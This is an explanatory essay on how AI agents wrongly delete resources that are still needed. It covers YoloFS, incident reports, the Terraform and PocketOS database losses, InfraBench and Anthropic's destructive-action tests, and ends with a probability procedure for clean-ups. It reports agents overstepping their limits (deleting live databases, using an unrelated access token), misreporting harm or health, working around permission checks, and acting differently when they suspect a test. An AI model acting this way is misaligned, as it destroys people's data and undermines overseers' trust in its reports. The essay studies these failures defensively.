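Switching off a spare server for a two-week trial leaves the company without a spare during that time. Suppose the main server fails at random, about once every two years, and a failure without a spare costs an extra $500,000. The chance of a failure during the trial is about 1.9 per cent, so the expected loss is about $9,500. In the other 98 per cent of cases nobody needs the spare, and the trial provides no evidence about what would happen if they did.

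A drill provides better evidence at less risk. The team can switch off the main server for an hour on a quiet morning, with the spare available, and see whether the spare takes over. If it does, the team knows what the spare is for. If nobody can get the spare working, the company learns this during the drill instead of during a real failure.

Trials can also destroy information. A program that can't save its results may throw them away, and unblocking the bucket won't bring them back. Before blocking writes, a team should check what known programs do when a write fails. It can't check this for programs it doesn't know about, which is a good reason to start with a short block during working hours.

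### Holding back an AI agent's changes

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao et al., 2026) applies a similar idea to AI agents that work on a person's computer. Many agents ask before they run a command, but some users tire of the questions and switch on "YOLO mode", which lets the agent run everything without asking. The paper surveys the harm agents have done to files (covered in the next section) and presents YoloFS, a filesystem that limits such harm.

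YoloFS stores an agent's changes separately from the user's files. If the agent deletes a folder, the folder disappears from the agent's view but stays on the disk. After each command, YoloFS saves a snapshot and lists the files that the command created, changed or deleted. If something looks wrong, the agent can return to an earlier snapshot. The agent can't accept its own changes, so when the work is done, the user reviews the remaining ones and accepts or rejects them.

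Undoing a command doesn't help if the command has already read a secret, such as a password file. So YoloFS also lets users set rules for particular files and folders, and it can pause a command to ask for permission.

The researchers tested YoloFS with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6. They used 11 small projects in which an ordinary command did hidden damage. For example, a code-checking tool also deleted source files. Nobody told the agent to look for damage. Some of the commands were short scripts that it could have read first, and others were compiled programs without source code.

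Without YoloFS, the agent let the damage happen in 10 of the 11 tasks. In the other, it worked out what the program did and asked the user before going ahead. With YoloFS, it noticed the damage and undid it in 8 of the 11. Because there were so few tasks, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the success rate with YoloFS is wide, from about 39 to 94 per cent.

In the other three tasks, the agent saw the changes but took them for normal behaviour. One script copied a project's source code to another folder and deleted the original, and the agent accepted this as part of publishing the project. The other two overwrote settings files. YoloFS still held back all these changes, so a user could have rejected them. The test didn't include human reviewers, so it doesn't show how many people would have noticed them.

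YoloFS also reduced the number of questions users were asked. On 112 routine file tasks, Claude Code needed the user's attention 0.4 times per task with YoloFS and 0.9 times without it. It completed 99 per cent of the tasks with YoloFS and 98 per cent without it. Users who are asked fewer questions should be less tempted to approve everything without reading.

The agent did best when a command's effects didn't fit its purpose, such as when a code checker deleted code. Looking for such a mismatch would help much less in a clean-up. If a user asks an agent to remove unused folders and it deletes one that somebody needs, the list of changes will show exactly what the user and the agent expected.

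When YoloFS holds back a deletion, the agent's own commands run as if the folder were gone, so a test that needs it may fail. But a payroll program running outside the agent's session still finds the folder, and won't fail until after the user has accepted the deletion. Holding back the deletion therefore isn't a trial shutdown either. To find programs like that, someone would have to block access to the real folder and wait.

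## AI agents and the chance of a missed dependency

An AI agent can find a storage bucket, conclude that nobody needs it and delete it within a minute. The agent has usually only just started working on the system, so it won't know that last January's tax run used the bucket unless someone wrote that down. Public reports describe many things that agents have destroyed, but they rarely explain why the agent thought the deletion was safe.

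### The public reports

Zhong and colleagues, who built YoloFS, collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026. Most were bug reports on the code-hosting site GitHub. The researchers left out cases where the user had asked for the destructive action. Of the 290, 158 described confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated an attack, and 83 described a weakness without showing that it had caused harm.

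In the 207 reports of harm or attacks, agents overwrote files in 44 per cent of cases, deleted them in 39 per cent and leaked secrets in 17 per cent. Some wiped entire drives. Where the reports showed whether the user could recover, 40 per cent of cases involved permanent loss, either total (23 per cent) or partial (17 per cent). Another 29 per cent took substantial work to repair.

Where the reports recorded the agent's reaction, 68 per cent of agents carried on as if nothing had gone wrong, 11 per cent gave a false account of what had happened, and 21 per cent recognised the harm. If that held generally, an agent's assurance that a clean-up went well would lower the estimated odds of harm by only about a fifth. The true reduction may be larger, because people are probably more likely to post about an agent that didn't notice its mistake.

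The reports can't show how often agents delete things wrongly, because people rarely post about sessions that went well. They also over-represent damage that people notice quickly. In the reports that recorded when users noticed the harm, 83 per cent noticed it at once.

The reports also don't show how often an agent mistook an unread file for an unneeded one. The researchers found that the model's behaviour contributed to 168 of the 290 reports, but they didn't count this mistake separately. The closest category is doing more than the task required, which has 50 reports. In one case, a user asked an agent to delete only the files it had created, and it deleted all the project's code. In another 27 reports, the agent used a tool incorrectly. One agent tried to delete a file named "~" and erased the user's home directory, because "~" is also shorthand for that directory. A better estimate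 of whether anyone needed the file wouldn't have prevented this, because the agent didn't delete the file it meant to.

### Two production databases

In February 2026 the engineer Alexey Grigorev was using Claude Code to move a website to Amazon's cloud. His alexeyondata account, *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, describes how the agent destroyed the live systems of another of his projects, the DataTalks.Club course platform. The agent had advised him to keep the two projects separate, but he combined them to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

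Grigorev used Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud resources and lists the ones it manages in a "state file". He had left this file on his old computer. Without it, Terraform treated the live systems as if they didn't exist and began to build a second set. The closed world assumption, that anything not on the list doesn't exist, failed here because it holds only if the list is complete. Grigorev noticed how many resources Terraform was creating and stopped it.

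So far the mistake had produced only duplicates. Grigorev asked the agent to use Amazon's command-line tool to work out which resources were new, and to delete only those. The agent reported that it had identified the duplicates and was deleting them. Meanwhile, Grigorev copied over the old state file so that the agent could compare the two sets. The agent replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the live platform. It then decided that deleting the duplicates through Terraform would be "cleaner and simpler", and ran a command that destroys everything in the state file.

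The agent had checked one list of resources and then deleted the resources on another, so its check may have been accurate. Fortune (2026) traces the loss to the setup mistake on the new laptop, but the live systems survived that mistake and disappeared only after the agent swapped the files and changed its method.

The command also deleted the automatic backups of a database that held two and a half years of coursework. When Grigorev looked for a backup in Amazon's console, he saw none, although an event log showed that Amazon had made one at two that morning. Amazon's support staff found a copy hidden from him and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. If he had taken the empty list as proof that no backup existed, he might have given up on recovering all the older courses.

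The second case involved PocketOS, which makes software that car-rental firms use to manage bookings. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, describes what happened in April 2026. An agent made by Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in the staging environment, a practice copy of the system, when it found that a credential didn't match. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS, though nobody had asked it to delete anything. It found an access token in an unrelated file and deleted the volume with a single request. The volume held the live database, and Railway stored the volume's backups there too.

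When Crane asked why, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and that it hadn't read Railway's documentation or checked whether other environments shared the volume. A model's explanation after the event isn't a reliable record of how it reached a decision, but this one fits what happened. SecureWorld's *When the Machine Guesses* adds that the request went through an older Railway interface, which lacked a safety check that newer tools have. PocketOS first restored a three-month-old backup. According to Farrant's *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds*, Crane confirmed the following Monday that the company had recovered its lost data.

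The PocketOS agent made a mistake about scope. It didn't infer from a lack of use that the database was unneeded. Rental firms relied on the database every day, so a short look at the exact volume the agent was about to delete would almost certainly have shown that it was in use. If a database receives one request a minute on average, at random times, the chance of seeing none in ten minutes is about one in 22,000.

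### Tests of destructive behaviour

Controlled tests can give a rate, at least for the situations that researchers set up. *InfraBench* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 combinations of agent and model on 12 jobs, such as recovering a damaged database or removing a crashed server from a group. Each combination had three attempts at each job, usually with a 30-minute limit. The agents passed 91.5 per cent of the checks on whether the system worked afterwards, but only 38.9 per cent of the checks on whether they had cleaned up.

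Only two of the jobs had clean-up checks, so 38.9 per cent is weak evidence about clean-ups in general. Most of these failures involved a kind of false retention, in which something was left behind, such as a marker for an incident that was over.

The researchers also used a language model to look for dangerous commands. It flagged 27 of 16,511 recorded commands, three of them for destroying files. One agent deleted live data from a database server it was supposed to repair. Most commands delete nothing, so three in 16,511 is not the rate at which agents' deletions are wrong. Gao and colleagues warn that an unflagged command was not necessarily safe, because they don't have a complete record of which commands the model reviewed.

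Inspecting a resource can damage it. In 13 of the 18 combinations, an agent opened a damaged database before copying its log of recent changes. Opening the database can make the database program discard changes needed for the repair. An agent should copy anything fragile before inspecting it.

Small differences in a user's instructions can also affect whether an agent does harm. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (Jones, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that rewrites ordinary requests, keeping them realistic and well-meant, until an agent does something harmful. In one example, a user wanted to create an account with limited access, and the agent weakened the login settings for the whole computer. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the system produced harm from up to 72.5 per cent of its starting points for operating-system tasks. Ordinary users would see harm much less often, because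 the system kept searching for wording that caused it. But a company that has tested an agent with one set of instructions can't assume that slightly different instructions are equally safe.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a document about the model's abilities and risks, describes a direct test for destructive actions. The model takes over a half-finished task that is hard to complete without side effects, and it is short of time and can't reach a human. It fails if it does something destructive that nobody authorised, or if it gives up without looking properly for a safe solution. Mythos Preview took destructive actions 0.3 per cent of the time and gave up too easily another 0.5 per cent.

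*Reckless Agentic Behavior*, hugobowne's summary of the card, gives total failure rates of 25.0 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5, 8.2 per cent for Opus 4.6 and 0.8 per cent for Mythos Preview. The Mythos Preview figure matches the sum of the two figures in the card. These totals combine opposite kinds of failure, so they aren't deletion rates. An agent that refused every clean-up would have a failure rate of 100 per cent without deleting anything.

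The test isn't entirely realistic, because another model simulates the results of the agent's commands. Anthropic reports on its Transparency Hub that Opus 4.7 mentioned being tested in about 9 per cent of transcripts, compared with roughly 1 per cent for three other Claude models. Inconsistencies in the simulated results prompted most of these remarks. If models are more careful when they suspect a test, the measured rates are too low.

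Anthropic's second test uses real coding sessions in which a model did something destructive without permission, such as deleting files. Researchers cut each session off just before that point and had a model choose the next action. According to hugobowne, Mythos Preview chose a destructive action 18 to 25 per cent of the time, and Opus 4.6 40 to 48 per cent. These rates are far above 0.3 per cent because the researchers selected sessions in which a model had acted destructively.

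Anthropic has since released several newer models. In its June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic says that the model still sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 has no separate section on destructive actions. It says that Mythos 5.1 is less likely than earlier models to ignore explicit constraints, but that monitoring caught rare cases of it working around broken permission checks. The 0.3 per cent figure describes an older model in one simulation, so it isn't a reliable estimate of the chance that a company's own agent will delete something needed.

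### Whether models notice what is missing

An agent judging an empty log has to notice what the log leaves out. Anthropic tested a simpler version of this skill on Mythos Preview. In 500 prompts, a user asked for something, such as a database query, that the model had no tool to do. Another 500 prompts lacked something the model needed, such as an attachment the user mentioned. Mythos Preview made things up less often than the other Claude models tested. Earlier models had frequently invented both a command and its output.

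An invented search result would be especially dangerous in a clean-up, because a made-up "no reads found" looks just like a real one. Whoever approves a deletion should therefore see the original search output or rerun the search.

A missing attachment is easier to notice than a gap in a log, though, because the user has mentioned the attachment, while nothing in a log of reads indicates that writes are left out. A model could do well on Anthropic's test and still treat an empty log as proof that nobody uses a bucket.

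Anthropic has also recorded lapses more like this one. The Mythos 5 card lists a case from internal use in which the model reported that a new software release was healthy without checking enough. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 says the company found a surprising number of cases in which the model confidently gave an answer it was unsure about. An agent's claim to be 99 per cent sure that nobody needs a bucket is therefore weak evidence unless someone has compared similar claims with what happened later.

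A model can also misjudge whether its actions have real consequences. In an assessment of cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic describes a simulated rerun of a scenario in which Mythos 5 had taken harmful actions. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took such actions less often, and only after stating, correctly, that their environment was simulated. But an agent that mistakes a live system for a simulation, or a live database for a practice copy, has in effect set the prior probability of need close to zero before looking at any log.

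### A full estimate for the bucket

Suppose a user asks an agent to clean up a cloud account, and the agent finds a bucket with no recorded reads. Suppose also that 30 per cent of the account's buckets are needed, and that programs read the needed ones on regular schedules. The table uses the formula for scheduled use to show how often the log would show no reads of a needed bucket.

| Reads of a needed bucket | Share of needed buckets | Missed in 1 day | Missed in 90 days | Missed in 400 days |
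|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily | 60% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Monthly | 25% | 97% | 0% | 0% |
| Yearly | 10% | 99.7% | 75% | 0% |
| Never visible in the log | 5% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| All needed buckets | 100% | 39% | 12.5% | 5% |

The last row shows the probability of missing a dependency. For 90 days, it is 10 per cent times 75 per cent, plus the 5 per cent that never appear, which comes to 12.5 per cent.

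In a hypothetical set of 1,000 buckets, 300 are needed and 700 are not. After 90 days, about 38 of the needed buckets have had no reads. None of the 700 unneeded buckets have had any either, assuming that the agent has filtered out virus scans and the like. The chance that a bucket with no reads is needed is therefore 38/738, or 5.1 per cent.

After one day, 117 needed buckets have had no logged reads, so the chance that a bucket with no logged reads is needed is 117/817, or 14.3 per cent. After 400 days, only the 15 needed buckets that never appear in the log remain, and the chance falls to 15/715, or 2.1 per cent.

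An agent that only watches current activity learns much less. The usual time limit in InfraBench is half an hour, and seeing no reads in that time lowers the chance of a missed dependency from 30 per cent to 29.7 per cent. Even a daily job has about a one-in-48 chance of running in that half-hour. The agent can often read a log that goes back months, and should do so before relying on what it sees during its own session.

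Most of the benefit comes from the first month of the log. After 30 days without a read, the chance that a bucket is needed has fallen to 5.7 per cent, and another 60 days lower it only to 5.1 per cent. After those 90 days, 38 needed buckets still have no logged reads. About 23 of them are read yearly, and the other 15 never appear in the log.

The agent can also search the company's code for the bucket's name. If the search finds a user for 80 per cent of those 38 buckets, between seven and eight needed buckets remain undetected. If it finds nothing for this bucket, the chance that the bucket is needed is about 7.5/707.5, or 1.1 per cent. A search that takes a few minutes therefore lowers the chance more than another 310 days of logs would. With both 400 days of logs and the search, the chance would be 0.4 per cent.

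At 1.1 per cent, the expected costs favour deleting the cache of resized pictures, whose threshold was 20 per cent, but not the only copy of the customer records, whose threshold was 0.1 per cent.

### Changing the assumptions

The next table shows how the results change with the prior and the mix of users. Each row changes one assumption from the original estimate, except that raising the share of yearly or invisible users also lowers the share of daily ones.

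| Assumption | 1 day | 90 days | 400 days | 90 days and code search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original estimate | 14.4% | 5.1% | 2.1% | 1.1% |
| Prior of 10% | 4.2% | 1.4% | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| Prior of 60% | 37% | 15.8% | 7.0% | 3.6% |
| 30% of needed buckets read yearly | 20.2% | 10.6% | 2.1% | 2.3% |
| 20% of needed buckets never visible | 18.8% | 10.6% | 7.9% | 2.3% |
| Reads at random times | 20.8% | 5.7% | 3.5% | 1.2% |

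Having more yearly users or more invisible users raises the 90-day figure to 10.6 per cent in either case, but a longer log helps detect only the yearly users.

The 80 per cent figure for the code search is probably optimistic if the agent only looks for the bucket's name in text files. The two text searches that Takamatsu and colleagues tested on a mathematical proof found only 16 and 45 per cent of the uses in other files. The rates for buckets may be quite different, but searches with those rates would lower the 90-day figure only to 4.3 and 2.9 per cent respectively.

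The search's success rate must also apply to the users that the log missed, rather than to all users. Suppose the search finds 80 per cent of the yearly jobs but only 20 per cent of the users that never appear in the log, because many of those are suppliers' scripts and people's spreadsheets. The estimate is then 2.3 per cent, about twice the original.

A company can estimate the mix from buckets that people have confirmed they need. Suppose it has 60 of these, and the log has never shown a read for three of them. That is 5 per cent, but with so few buckets the 95 per cent range is about 1 to 14 per cent. After 400 days without a read, the chance that a bucket is needed could then be anywhere from 0.4 to 5.6 per cent. The company must identify the 60 buckets from a source other than the log.

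The agent can also easily count the same evidence twice. Suppose the 30 per cent came from an earlier clean-up in which the team investigated only buckets with no reads in 90 days. That figure is then already the chance that a bucket with no recent reads is needed, and the agent would be wrong to lower it to 5.1 per cent because of another empty 90-day log.

### A procedure for the agent

The agent can follow these steps before it deletes anything.

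1. **State what it checked and for how long.** The agent should look up the bucket's exact identifier, confirm which environment it belongs to, and make sure that the log covers that bucket. It should then report "no reads recorded from 7 September to 5 December" instead of "unused". If it later changes its method of deletion, it should compare the new list of things to be deleted with the list it checked.

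2. **List the blind spots.** It should read the log's settings and documentation, make a test read and see whether the log records it. It should also ask whether someone might need the bucket without reading it, for example as an emergency copy.

3. **Estimate the miss probability.** It should take the prior and the mix of users from the company's records where possible, show the calculation, and repeat it with less favourable assumptions. Someone should fix these inputs before the clean-up starts. Otherwise an agent trying to finish its task could choose numbers that allow the deletion.

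4. **Ask the owner.** "Does anything of yours read or write this bucket, even once a year, and would you need it after a failure?" is a better question than "Is this still in use?" Suppose an owner would recognise 70 per cent of the needs that the log and code search missed. A considered "no" then lowers the chance from 1.1 to 0.3 per cent. The lack of a reply usually counts for much less.

5. **Choose a reversible step.** The agent can block access while keeping the contents, and set an alarm for refused requests. Its own session may end within hours, so it must also give a person or a scheduled job the task of checking the alarm.

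6. **Record the reasons.** The record should be in a file or ticket outside the agent's conversation. Zhong and colleagues found 28 reports in which an agent lost track of its instructions because the software running it had shortened a long conversation.

For the bucket, the record might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Resource | Full identifier, finance account, live environment |
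| Window | 7 September to 5 December, no reads |
| Blind spots | The log omits writes, and there were no outages in the window |
| Estimate | 5.1% from the log and 1.1% after the code search, or 2.9% if the search finds only 45% of the users the log missed |
| Owner | Asked the finance team on 5 December, no reply yet |
| Action | Blocked reads and writes, kept the contents, set an alarm |
| Earliest deletion | 1 March, after the tax run, if a named person approves |

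The date in the last row allows for the January tax program, including a late run in February, but not for an unrecorded job that runs every summer. If the bucket might hold the only copy of something valuable, the company should wait a full year or keep a copy elsewhere.

Telling an agent to follow the procedure doesn't guarantee that it will. In 38 of the reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, an agent ignored an explicit instruction. PocketOS's agent was also working under rules that prohibited unrequested destructive actions. Filters that block particular commands are unreliable too, because an agent that can't delete a file with one command may use another.

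Crane concludes that the companies whose systems carry out the deletions should enforce the limits. For example, an agent's account might have permission to block access to a bucket but not to delete it. Since his own loss, Grigorev no longer lets agents run Terraform commands at all. He reviews every plan and runs each destructive command himself, which is safer but takes more of his time. Requiring a person only for the final, irreversible deletion seems a reasonable compromise for most companies.

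### Checking the agent's judgement

A company can test whether an agent takes account of how much a log could have shown. It describes the same bucket several times, always with an empty log, and changes only what the log covers. With the original assumptions, the right answers are:

| What the agent learns about the empty log | Chance that the bucket is needed |
|---|---|
| It covers half an hour | 29.7% |
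| It covers 90 days, but logging worked only for the last 10 | 11.9% |
| It covers 90 days | 5.1% |
| It covers 400 days | 2.1% |

An agent that gives roughly the same answer each time is responding to the words "no reads" and ignoring the window. The company should also try a version where the agent has to discover the logging gap itself, since nobody is likely to point it out during a real clean-up.

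The company can then compare the agent's estimates with what engineers find when they trace the users of a random sample of buckets. If the agent gave each of 300 buckets a 1 per cent chance of being needed, about three should turn out to be needed. If the engineers find ten, the estimates are almost certainly too low, or the mistakes share a cause, such as a kind of read that the log doesn't record. The company should stop the agent's deletions until it knows which.
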